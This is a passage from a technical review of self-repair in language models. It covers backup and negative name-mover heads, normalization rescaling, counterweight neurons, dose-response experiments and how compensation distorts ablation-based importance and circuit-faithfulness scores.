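Evidence from newer models suggests that compensation is common. Gupta and colleagues found partial repair in the Pythia, OPT and Llama families. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false. As they weakened the main signal for the right answer, 52 of the 81 downstream units they examined shifted towards that answer.

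Layers can also counteract each other without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, and the reversal was stronger when the previous layer had added more. Weakening one of these layers should therefore make the next one reverse less, which would look like self-repair. But the pattern is absent from GPT-2, where backup heads are best documented, so it can't be the only source of self-repair.

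The degree of redundancy also differs between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that process both images and text, in cases where an image conflicts with what the model has learned. It ablated a group of heads that promote one of the competing answers, first together and then one at a time. In Qwen-VL 7B, no single head could change the answer in 85.5% of the cases where removing the group did. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Many heads that each contribute a little would produce this result even if none responded to the loss of another, so it is evidence of redundancy but not necessarily of self-repair.

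Researchers often find some self-repair when they ablate late heads or attention layers that have a sizeable direct effect. It usually restores only part of what the ablation removes, and the amount varies with the token, the task and the step of the computation that was ablated. A small ablation effect in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, but researchers can't assume a backup exists without measuring how the model responds to that particular ablation.

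## Which parts of a model do the compensating?

After an ablation lowers the answer's score, the score can recover through the model's final normalization, neurons in later MLP layers, or two kinds of later attention heads. More than one of these can respond to the same ablation. Only one kind of head, the backup heads, takes over the ablated component's work. The normalization rescales whatever is left. The neurons and the other kind of head lower the answer's score in the intact model, and they lower it less after the ablation.

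### The final normalization

An ablation usually makes the residual stream smaller. The final normalization then divides by a smaller number, so the remaining contributions have a larger effect on the output.

Suppose the stream holds two numbers, 16 and 12, so its size is √(16² + 12²) = 20. Let the answer's logit be ten times the first number divided by the size, which gives 8. If one head supplies 7 of the 16, its direct effect is 10 × 7/20 = 3.5. Ablating the head leaves 9 and 12, and the size falls to 15. The logit would drop to 4.5 if the divisor stayed at 20, but dividing by 15 gives 10 × 9/15 = 6. The ablation therefore lowers the logit by 2 instead of 3.5. The remaining 1.5 counts as self-repair, although no other component changed its output.

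Rushing and Nanda derive the general rule for a head that has only the normalization after it:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Here S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ is the divisor after it. In the example, S/S′ is 4/3, so the two terms are 2.67 and −4.67. The normalization restores an amount equal to the remaining logit (4.5) times the proportional increase (one third).

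Removing a head shortens the residual stream because components that support the same answer write in similar directions, so the head's output tends to point partly along the rest of the stream. Replacing that output with one from unrelated text usually doesn't restore the length, because the replacement is unlikely to point the same way.

Real changes in the divisor are much smaller than in the example. Rushing and Nanda ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Even a ratio of 1.02 matters, because the logits of two tokens can differ by 10, which makes a 2% change worth 0.2 logits, and a head's direct effect is often significant at 1 logit.

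To estimate the normalization's overall contribution, they took each head's total self-repair, subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the remainder to the normalization. On each head's top 2% of tokens, this remainder averaged around 30% of the head's direct effect across many layers, after they capped each token's share between 0 and 100%. They call this figure directional rather than precise. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If the model restored 60% of a head's direct effect, and normalization accounted for 30% of the direct effect, normalization would account for half of the repair.

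### Why a later audit found at most 4.5%

Ahmad and colleagues checked whether the normalization could explain the shifts they saw when models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried much of the signal for the right verdict. The researchers replaced these neurons' activations with values from a matching statement of the opposite truth, and also pushed them further in the same direction. They recorded the divisor in the final normalization on 50 pairs of statements in each of three models, and examined one strongly responding neuron per model.

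If only the divisor had changed, each neuron's contribution would have been multiplied by the same positive factor and kept its sign. In Gemma, one neuron's contribution on true statements went from opposition (−1.42) to support (+1.22) under the strongest intervention, a rise of 2.64. Multiplying −1.42 by the factor, 0.926, gives about −1.31, so rescaling explains about 0.1 of the rise, or 4%. The highest share in any case was 4.5%. In half the cases, rescaling alone would have shifted the contribution in the wrong direction.

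The two estimates differ partly because they come from different interventions. Deleting a head removes a large output that was adding to the residual stream's length. Ahmad and colleagues instead replaced the output with another value, sometimes a larger one, so the stream didn't necessarily shrink. Under their strongest interventions, it often grew. They say their result doesn't carry over to deletion.

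The percentages also measure different things. The 30% is the rescaling of the answer's whole logit relative to the ablated head's direct effect, while the 4.5% is the rescaling of one neuron's contribution relative to the change in that contribution. The same small factor can add noticeably to a large logit while having little effect on a small contribution. On false statements in Gemma, replacing the activations with natural values scaled everything up by 8%, so the normalization was active there. The audit rules out normalization as the reason these neurons changed sides, but doesn't show how much of the total score it restored.

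### Neurons that cancel part of a head's output

The erasure that McGrath and colleagues described can also be partial. Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and downstream neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The head's direct effect was 1, so self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

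The neurons must be responding to the head itself. If an earlier component caused both the head to promote an answer and the neurons to suppress it, the neurons would suppress it just as much after the head was ablated, and there would be no self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues saw the pattern in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M to find out which neurons were responsible. They took the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most and identified the neuron that compensated most on each. Most of these neurons had been lowering the right token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so measuring only its total effect would have missed the neurons that lowered it.

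A handful of neurons often accounted for nearly all of the final MLP layer's repair. Rushing and Nanda repeated the measurement in four models whose final MLP layers have between 3,072 and 11,008 neurons, each time ablating one head with a large average direct effect. In Llama-7B, the single most responsive neuron restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens tested.

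About 60% of the neurons in the layer barely changed, while the other 40% shifted slightly in both directions and largely cancelled each other out. The top neurons can restore more than the whole layer does, because other neurons shift the opposite way. In Llama-7B, only the most responsive neuron had typically been opposing the answer before the ablation, so anti-erasure doesn't account for all the neurons that restored something.

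The neurons that do the repair vary from token to token. Rushing and Nanda listed the ten most responsive neurons for each token in Pythia-160M, and no neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists. They suggest that different neurons suppress different groups of related words. Removing a neuron that restored the score on one prompt may therefore have no effect on another.

### Heads that suppress a predicted word

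The negative name movers in GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the correct answer, "Mary", in the IOI task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains this as a side effect of something useful that the heads do on ordinary text.

After "All's fair in love and", earlier components in the model predict "love" because that word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. It happens only when earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text.

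They found copy suppression in the head's weights. For 96% of the vocabulary, predicting a token made the head attend most strongly to that same token. For 85%, the token the head attended to was among the ten it suppressed most. They then ablated everything in the head's output except copy suppression. On ordinary web text, what remained reproduced 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

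In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", which causes the negative name movers to attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Without the name movers, there is much less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the signal that the negative name movers received from the name movers with one from a prompt with three unrelated names. Before the replacement, the negative name movers attended more to "Mary" than to the first "John". Afterwards, the difference in attention was 0.08 for head 10.7 and close to zero for head 11.10, so the heads no longer singled out either name for suppression.

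To calculate how much of the repair came from these heads, they ablated the name movers and measured each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after:

share of self-repair = increase in this head's contribution / sum of the changes in all later components' contributions

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the compensation. This fits what Gong and colleagues found when they repeated the knockout. In their experiment, the model restored 2.24 logits, and 1.17 of those came from heads outside the list of backups. A 39% share would be about 0.87 logits, or three quarters of what the heads outside the list supplied. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts.

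The suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. If a researcher ablates head 10.7, the predicted word keeps a higher score, so head 11.10 has more to suppress, and self-repair holds the score down. McDougall and colleagues attribute up to half of 10.7's effect through later components to its connection with 11.10.

### Backup heads

Backup heads and negative name movers both raise the logit difference after the knockout, but their attention changes in opposite directions:

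| | Negative name movers | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of attending to "Mary" | Lowers its logit | Raises its logit |
| Influence of working name movers | More attention to "Mary" | Less attention to "Mary" |
| Change when the name movers are gone | Attend to "Mary" less and suppress it less | Attend to "Mary" more and copy it more strongly |

An attention head's query, computed at the current position, determines which earlier positions the head attends to. McDougall and colleagues used the model's weights to calculate how a name mover's output would change the queries of later heads for 141 names. When a name mover copied a name, its output shifted the backup heads' queries away from that name and the negative name movers' queries towards it.

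Ahmad and colleagues later found a similar connection in ten heads of layers 10 and 11. The more closely a head's query weights matched the name movers' output, the more strongly the head responded when the researchers altered that output (a rank correlation of 0.82). The weights that determine what a head can be matched with, or what it copies, showed no such relation. Ten heads is a small sample, but the result supports the idea that name movers mainly influence where later heads attend.

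It is less clear what the backup heads detect in the name movers' output. The part that raises the logit of "Mary" would represent the model's current prediction, but when McDougall and colleagues removed only that part from the signal reaching the later heads' queries, most of the backup heads hardly changed their contributions. So something else in the output controls them, which the study doesn't identify. Even for the negative name movers, the part that raises "Mary" explains only some of the attention. Copy suppression is a reasonably complete account of what head 10.7 does, but there is no equally complete account of what makes a backup head respond.

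### Does dropout explain self-repair?

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout leads to backup components, because a model that often loses parts during training should benefit from having others that can do the same job.

But DeepMind used neither dropout nor related methods that randomly skip whole layers when training the model that shows the Hydra effect. Copy suppression also appears in the Pythia models, which had no dropout, although McDougall and colleagues found it weaker there than in GPT-2.

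Dropout may contribute to that difference, but the models also differ in other ways. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, while Pythia uses separate ones. With a shared matrix, a token's own representation tends to raise its score as the next token, so the model would have more unwanted repetition to suppress. Neither study trained the same model with and without dropout, which would be necessary to isolate its effect.

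Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but part of the effect follows arithmetically from the normalization and needs no explanation from training. They also warn that ablation can put a model into internal states that no real input would produce. The model's response to such a state may be an accidental result of how its components interact.

Counterweights oppose another component's signal and push back less when that signal weakens. They may exist because this opposition is useful in the intact model. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the negative heads may limit overconfidence. When a model is already nearly certain, becoming more certain reduces its loss only slightly if it is right but increases it a lot if it is wrong. Head 10.7 reduces GPT-2 small's overconfidence, whereas most other heads increase it. Another possibility is that early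 heads learn to copy words too readily and later heads correct for it. The researchers present both explanations as speculation, and a head's use in the finished model need not be the reason it formed. Under either explanation, training would favour suppression for its effect on ordinary predictions, and self-repair would follow when an ablation removes the signal being suppressed.

### Layers that correct the current guess

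Rushing and Nanda propose a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that the residual stream carries a running prediction of the next token, and that many components reduce the error in the prediction they receive. If one of these components is missing, the error it would have corrected remains, and a later component can correct it. Self-repair would then be a by-product of how the model normally works.

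The hypothesis fits the gradual way predictions form across layers. It also fits the backup heads, which copy names on ordinary text without any ablation. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads started copying the name. They appear to have been able to do this all along, but in the intact model they read a stream into which the name has already been copied.

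In another experiment, Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to its own input and ran the head again. If heads respond to what is still missing from their input, this should reduce their direct effect. The direct effect of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium did fall, and it fell further as they added more of its output. But the direct effect of other heads rose, and some heads showed a mixture of both. The result shows that some heads can detect their own contribution, but not that heads generally do.

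Some findings don't fit the hypothesis well. Previous-token and induction heads seem to have little backup. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit prepare a signal that the name movers need, not a rough answer for later layers to refine. In the test of backup heads' queries, removing the "Mary" part of the signal affected these heads less than it should have if they simply responded to an incomplete guess. Rushing and Nanda allow for a separate signal that a task is complete, which would fit better, but they haven't found one.

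### Evidence from disturbed activations and inputs

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) looked for correction by disturbing the residual stream instead of ablating a component. They compared residual streams from real text with artificial ones that had similar statistics, in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Real streams generally grow as they pass through the layers, but the artificial ones shrank at many layers, which means the layers' outputs pointed partly against them. Such opposition is unlikely to happen by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions.

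After more layers, the artificial streams began to grow at nearly the rate of real ones. Finlayson and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had moved the artificial streams towards states that real text produces. They also found that layers tend to squeeze together states close to a real one, which would reduce the effect of a small disturbance. They attribute the correction mainly to MLP layers, where both McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda had found erasure.

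Correction that returns the stream to a normal state keeps the output coherent, but after a large disturbance it may lead to a different answer. Finlayson and colleagues found one region of states in which Llama 3 8B Instruct complies with a request and another in which it refuses. Pushing the stream into the refusal region at a single token was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. They didn't ablate heads or measure how much of a lost logit came back, so the link to self-repair after ablation remains an inference.

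Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged the input instead. They trained small transformers without MLP layers only on correct arithmetic sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The larger, ten-layer model still predicted the right number about half the time when 40% of the earlier numbers were corrupted. Switching off all eight heads in a single layer changed accuracy little on average, although an average over layers could hide one that mattered.

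Models can therefore recover from damage that was absent from their training, and they can do so without MLP layers. But every step in an arithmetic sequence follows the same rule, so the undamaged numbers may be enough to work out the next one. Ablating a head removes a step in processing the prompt but leaves the prompt itself intact. Garg and Beck describe the two problems as related but distinct.

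They also trained the larger model further on moderately corrupted sequences. It could then tolerate 90% corruption before its accuracy fell to half, with no measurable loss on clean sequences. The model could recover without this training, but the training made recovery much stronger. Dropout could similarly strengthen a tendency to self-repair that models have without it.

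## Does ablation switch on a reserve or release an existing opposition?

A component's contribution can rise after an ablation for two reasons. The ablation may activate a component that was idle, or it may weaken a signal that the component was already responding to. Gong and colleagues describe GPT-2 small's backup heads as dormant, with little effect until the name movers are ablated. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that a downstream component always responds to the primary signal with the same strength, and that ablation only reveals this response by changing the signal.

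Ordinary ablation can't show whether it switches on a reserve or releases an existing opposition, because it compares the model only with and without the primary component. A component that switches on at some level of damage can show the same increase as one that responds in proportion to the damage.

Gong and colleagues support their view partly with a proof that, in an intact model, a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when ablated alone. No score based on these measurements can tell the two apart, yet only the backup matters once the primary components are gone. The proof shows that such a backup is possible but doesn't show that trained models contain one. The documented backups in GPT-2 small don't fit the description exactly, because as a group they already gave the answer some support in the intact model.

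### Changing the primary signal by degrees

Ahmad and colleagues varied the primary signal in steps to distinguish a switch from a proportional response. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B to judge statements true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The score was the average logit of the right verdict minus that of the wrong one, with each average taken over spellings such as "true" and "True". They kept only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

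In each model, they identified a core of one or two MLP neurons that supported the right verdict on both true and false statements. They measured the core's importance by replacing its activations with those from the partner statement. In Llama, where the core is a single neuron, the score summed over both statements fell from 7.78 to 3.67, a loss of 52.7%. The other three models have two core neurons each, and their scores fell by between 53.9% and 56.6%.

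The researchers then used the weights alone to select downstream units to observe. They looked for units whose output strongly raises or lowers the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". Most were MLP neurons, and the rest were smaller parts of attention heads or combinations of neurons. Of the 97 units selected, 81 come after a core neuron and can therefore respond to it.

They set the core's signal with a number they call the dose, λ. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement at hand and a′ its activation on the partner. With the midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast Δ = a′ − a, they set the neuron's activation to

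a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ

Suppose the neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. For the true statement, m is 3 and Δ is −4, which gives three reference points:

- λ = +1 leaves the activation at 5, as in the intact model.
- λ = 0 sets it to 3, which doesn't favour either verdict.
- λ = −1 sets it to 1, the value from the opposite statement.

To measure a unit's contribution at a given dose, they ran the model with the core at that dose. They then repeated the run, replacing the unit's activation with its activation from the partner statement, where the core was at the same dose. The unit's contribution is the amount by which the score fell. A negative contribution means the unit pushed the model away from the right verdict.

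### Where ordinary ablations fall on the scale

Solving the equation for λ gives the dose that corresponds to any replacement value v:

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

Each standard ablation is a way of choosing v. The last column uses the true statement from the example.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Dose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2m/Δ | −1.5 |
| Mean | average activation ā | 2(m − ā)/Δ | 0 if ā = 3 |
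| Resample | activation on another prompt, a″ | 2(m − a″)/Δ | +1 if a″ = 5, −1 if a″ = 1 |

In this example, zero ablation pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does. It would remove the signal only if the midpoint were zero. Resample ablation can leave the signal unchanged or reverse it, depending on which prompt the replacement comes from.

Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference prompts contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but the dose for an individual pair can be far from 0. If ā is 3.5 instead of 3, the dose in the example is +0.25. For a pair with activations of 3.2 and 2.8, the same ā gives a dose of +2.5, because dividing by a small contrast magnifies the error. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value under mean ablation. The researcher doesn't choose these doses, and their variation from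 prompt to prompt may explain some of the irregularity in earlier measurements of self-repair.

The scale is a limited guide to ordinary ablation because zero ablation gives the core neuron the same activation on both statements of a pair. In the example, the true statement gets a dose of −1.5 and the false one +1.5. The core then no longer distinguishes the statements, so its influence cancels out of the measured contribution, just as it does when both doses are 0. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a fixed replacement can release a unit's opposition but can't reverse the signal behind it. To reverse the signal, the researcher has to push each statement towards its opposite.

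### The straight-line response

Ahmad and colleagues propose that between the intact activation and the opposite one, a unit's contribution follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + gain × λ

"Own" is a unit's contribution at dose 0, where the core carries no information about the verdict, so the contribution must come from information the unit receives by other routes. The gain is the change in contribution per unit of dose. A unit with a negative gain is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive gain is a relay, which passes the signal on and contributes less as the signal weakens.

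Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral promotes the word "false". Its fitted values are −0.393 for own and −0.398 for the gain, so

- at dose +1, E = −0.393 − 0.398 = −0.791
- at dose 0, E = −0.393
- at dose −1, E = −0.393 + 0.398 = +0.005

The measured averages were close to this, at −0.77 on true statements and −0.75 on false ones in the intact model, and +0.02 and +0.05 at dose −1. Removing the core's signal therefore halves the neuron's opposition to the right verdict. An ablation study would count this 0.4-logit change as self-repair, even though the neuron still opposes the right verdict.

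The researchers fitted each line to the doses +1, 0 and −1, using one gain per unit but separate values of *own* for true and false statements. Of the 81 downstream units, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the remaining 13, seven had gains close to zero and the other six narrowly missed the threshold.

They then tested the fitted lines at doses of +0.5 and −0.5, which they had left out of the fit. The lines explained 91% of the variance in Llama, 90% in Qwen, 80% in Gemma and 65% in Mistral. The typical error was 9% of the range of a unit's contribution.

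The size of a unit's gain is also related to the weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes to the residual stream with the directions each downstream unit reads. Units better aligned with the core tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This supports the idea that the response depends on connections present before ablation. But the alignment doesn't predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it is about as closely related to the unit's contribution in the intact model as to its gain.

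The untuned versions of the four models showed the same kind of response in the same units, so instruction tuning did not create it. But the same law can describe very different amounts of compensation, from major in Qwen to negligible in Llama. Moving Qwen's core from dose +1 to −1 lowered the score by 10.3 logits over the two statements, while the contribution of its strongest counterweight rose by 4.7. In Llama, the score fell by 4.1 logits and the strongest counterweight's contribution rose by 0.14.

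### The same test on the IOI heads

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. The two prompts in each pair had the names swapped. Ten of the heads they examined are in later layers, where the change can reach them. Seven of those ten had a reliable gain and a nearly straight-line response, and all seven were counterweights.

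The strongest counterweight was head 10.7, a negative name mover, with a gain of −0.89. The next strongest was backup head 11.2, at −0.13. Head 10.0, one of the three original name movers, was also a counterweight, so a primary component of the intact model can also compensate for the loss of other primary components.

Two heads on the 2022 list of backups, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no reliable response. The result for 10.6 is puzzling because Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution tripled when they removed all three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues changed only two name movers and measured a total effect, which may explain the difference. Their result also depends on the source of each head's replacement activation. In the IOI experiment, they took it from an intact run on the partner prompt. When they took it from a run at the same dose, as in the true/false experiments, all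 ten heads responded reliably, though the lines predicted the held-back doses less well.

The remaining head, 11.10, had a clearly curved response. It receives much of the core's influence through head 10.7, which was also changing. When the researchers treated 10.7 as part of the core and set its dose too, the response of 11.10 became almost straight. A curved response can therefore come from a component between the core and the head, so it isn't enough to show that the head has switched on.

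### Does a straight line rule out dormancy?

If a backup stayed inactive until the damage passed some threshold, its contribution would be flat at low doses and then rise. A straight line through all five doses is strong evidence against a single threshold. The gradual response that Gong and colleagues saw in GPT-2 small's backups is also evidence against one.

The lines are averages over hundreds of prompts, though. If a unit switched on at a different dose for each prompt, with the doses spread evenly between +1 and −1, the average would still be a straight line. Ruling this out would require the responses on individual prompts.

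A straight line is also compatible with a component that does nothing in the intact model. In McGrath and colleagues' toy model, the backup switched on when the first component's output x no longer matched the input u. A simple subtraction can do the same job:

f = u − x

In the intact model, x equals u, so f is 0. If x falls to half of u, f supplies the other half, and if x falls to 0, f supplies all of u. This backup contributes nothing until there is a loss, and then contributes in exact proportion to it.

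In the straight-line law, this happens whenever own = −gain, because then E(+1) = own + gain = 0. A unit in Mistral comes close. The table compares it with neuron 8773 and a unit from an attention head, using contributions calculated from the fitted values.

| Unit in Mistral | Own | Gain | Dose +1 | Dose 0 | Dose −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 8773, layer 31 | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | +0.005 |
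| Neuron 4907, layer 24 | +0.095 | −0.093 | +0.002 | +0.095 | +0.188 |
| Part of head 20, layer 22 | +0.302 | −0.083 | +0.219 | +0.302 | +0.385 |

All three are counterweights, but only neuron 8773 opposes the right verdict in the intact model. Neuron 4907 contributes almost nothing in the intact model, so it would look dormant if judged by its contribution. The part of head 20 already supports the right verdict and supports it more as the core's signal weakens, although a straight line fits its data less well. A unit can therefore have a negative gain without opposing the right verdict, because a negative gain means only that the core's signal lowers the unit's contribution.

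So the two accounts are partly compatible. Neuron 4907 has a standing response to the core, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, but it supports the answer only when the core's signal weakens, which fits the recruitment view. Describing self-repair as the release of an existing opposition is accurate for neuron 8773 but misleading for neuron 4907, unless "opposition" refers only to the direction of the response.

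The straight line is an approximation. The 68 units passed a test for nonzero gain, which doesn't establish that their responses were straight. A curve through the same three fitted doses predicted the held-back doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error, after allowing for measurement uncertainty. The curvature was usually small and allowing for it barely changed the gains, so the main conclusion still holds. But the researchers accept that their data don't show that the response is a straight line rather than another smooth shape.

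Beyond dose −1, most responses leveled off, and only 10 of the 68 units stayed on their lines. The contribution of Qwen's strongest counterweight, summed over both statements, rose from −5.7 to +8.7, but it reached that peak at dose −7, where core activations were far outside the range that either statement normally produces. At dose −1 the neuron still opposed the right verdict, and it began to support that verdict only when the model was already giving the wrong one.

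The result is also limited because Ahmad and colleagues looked only at units whose output has a recognizable connection with truth or falsity. Their sample would miss any compensating component without such an output, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays can't be assumed to hold for the whole model. Apart from the IOI test, they studied only one kind of judgement at a single token position. The dose scale has a natural zero because this judgement has two opposite verdicts. With more than two possible answers, each downstream unit may need its own scale.

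### What each account explains best

Release better explains repair by components that work against the answer in the intact model, such as the negative name movers and the MLP neurons that cancel part of an earlier head's output. These components can contribute to repair without detecting damage or changing their function. The dose scale also helps explain why the amount of repair varies with the ablation method, since the methods change the signal by different amounts.

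Backup heads fit this description less well. McDougall and colleagues found that the backup heads did not have large negative effects before the name movers were ablated, so there was little existing opposition for ablation to release. After the ablation, the backup heads copied the right name more strongly. Ahmad and colleagues' negative gains are consistent with this, but a gain measures only the size and direction of a response, so it doesn't distinguish a head that stops suppressing the answer from one that starts supporting it.

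Recruitment better describes how the model's dependence on these heads changes. The joint ablation of both groups showed that the model relies on the backups far more once the name movers are gone, which doesn't follow from the fact that the backups always respond to the name movers. Gong and colleagues' scores address this dependence directly, whereas a gain doesn't show how much of the final answer depends on a component.

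So far, most of the units Ahmad and colleagues tested appear to respond gradually rather than switch on. This does not settle whether a backup was already contributing before the ablation, which varies by component. The clearest evidence against the release account would be a component that does not respond to small reductions in the primary signal and starts to contribute only after a larger loss. Ahmad and colleagues agree that finding one would refute their account in that setting, and say their results do not rule one out elsewhere.

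## How does self-repair distort importance and faithfulness scores?

When a researcher ablates a component alone, self-repair makes it look less important than it is. Self-repair can also let a circuit that is missing part of the mechanism pass a faithfulness test. Both errors appear in models simple enough to work out by hand.

### A model with a backup

Let a primary component P write p = 3, and let a backup B write 0.8(3 − p). The output is their sum:

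output = p + 0.8(3 − p)

In the intact model B writes 0, so P supplies the whole output. If a researcher zeroes P, B writes 2.4.

| Ablated | P writes | B writes | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| P and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Ablating one component at a time gives P an importance of 0.6 and B an importance of 0, but ablating both gives them a combined importance of 3. P's score is a fifth of what it contributes to the intact model.

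Self-repair distorts faithfulness differently, by inflating the score of a backup component. When a researcher tests the circuit {P} by ablating B, the output stays at 3, so {P} scores 100%. Testing the circuit {B} requires ablating P, which makes B respond. The output is 2.4, so {B} scores 80% even though B does nothing in the intact model. If B restored 90% of the loss, {B} would pass a threshold that researchers still use. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which traces refusal and sycophancy in language models, counts a circuit as faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs.

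The perfect score of {P} fairly describes the intact model but doesn't show what the model does after damage. Removing P leaves 2.4 in the full model and 0 in the circuit {P}. Of the three tests Wang and colleagues proposed, only completeness detects this gap. Minimality doesn't, because P clearly matters in a circuit that contains nothing else. The IOI circuit includes backup heads because of this kind of gap.

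### A model with a counterweight

Now replace B with a counterweight that writes −0.3p:

output = p − 0.3p

The intact output is 3 − 0.9 = 2.1. Ablating P costs 2.1 instead of 3, because the counterweight stops pushing back.

The faithfulness of {P} now depends on how the researcher ablates the counterweight. Zeroing it gives an output of 3, which is 143% of the intact output. Holding it at its mean of −0.9 gives 2.1, or 100%. The mean depends on the reference prompts, so if p is 0 on those prompts, the counterweight's mean is also 0 and the score returns to 143%.

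The 100% score doesn't show that the circuit is complete, because a fixed −0.9 matches the counterweight only when p is 3. When p is 1, the full model outputs 0.7 and the circuit outputs 0.1.

### Interaction effects in activation patching

In a real model, a researcher usually measures importance by noising, which copies a component's output from a corrupted prompt into a clean run. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that this measurement mixes two quantities:

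noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The denoising effect is what the component achieves when the rest of the model starts from the corrupted prompt. They treat it as the component's own effect. The interaction is the amount by which that effect changes when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt instead. With the earlier notation, where Y(a, S(a′)) is the score on prompt a when S has its outputs from prompt a′,

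interaction = Y(a, S(a)) − Y(a, S(a′)) − Y(a′, S(a)) + Y(a′, S(a′))

A small extension of the backup model shows where the interaction comes from. Suppose B writes 0.8(u − p), where p is P's output and u is a value B reads from the prompt. Both p and u are 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table compares this B with one that can't write a negative number.

| Run | p | u | Output, B unrestricted | Output, B never negative |
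|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Clean, P corrupted | 0 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Corrupted, P restored | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When B can't go negative, P has a denoising effect of 3, a noising effect of 0.6 and an interaction of −2.4. The negative interaction reveals the backup. When B is unrestricted, both effects are 0.6 and the interaction is 0, although B still restores 2.4 of the 3 that P loses in the clean run. An interaction near zero therefore doesn't rule out self-repair. This matters in practice because most of the downstream units that Ahmad and colleagues measured responded almost linearly.

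Interactions are hard to avoid in a transformer. The residual stream carries information past every component, and later layers process the component's output together with everything that went around it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component's output) × (change in what bypasses it) × (largest curvature of the later computation)

The changes are the differences in activations between the clean and corrupted prompts. The interaction is small if the two prompts produce similar activations, and it is zero if the later computation just adds the two changes together.

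### Interactions in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effects of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each pair had an IOI sentence and a sentence from the same template with three unrelated names. The table shows the effects of six heads, in logits.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
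| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 2 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of any head, but the interaction cancels 89% of it. The distortion is worse for head 9.6, because corrupting it raises the logit difference. Noising therefore ranks it next to the two negative name movers, as if it worked against the right answer.

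Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the negative interactions of the name movers "backup compensation", but the negative name movers may also contribute to them. In the clean run, these heads can attend to an earlier "Mary" and suppress it. The corrupted sentences use different names, so when a researcher restores head 9.9 in one of them, there is usually no earlier "Mary" to suppress. The interaction alone doesn't show how much of the −2.281 comes from this difference.

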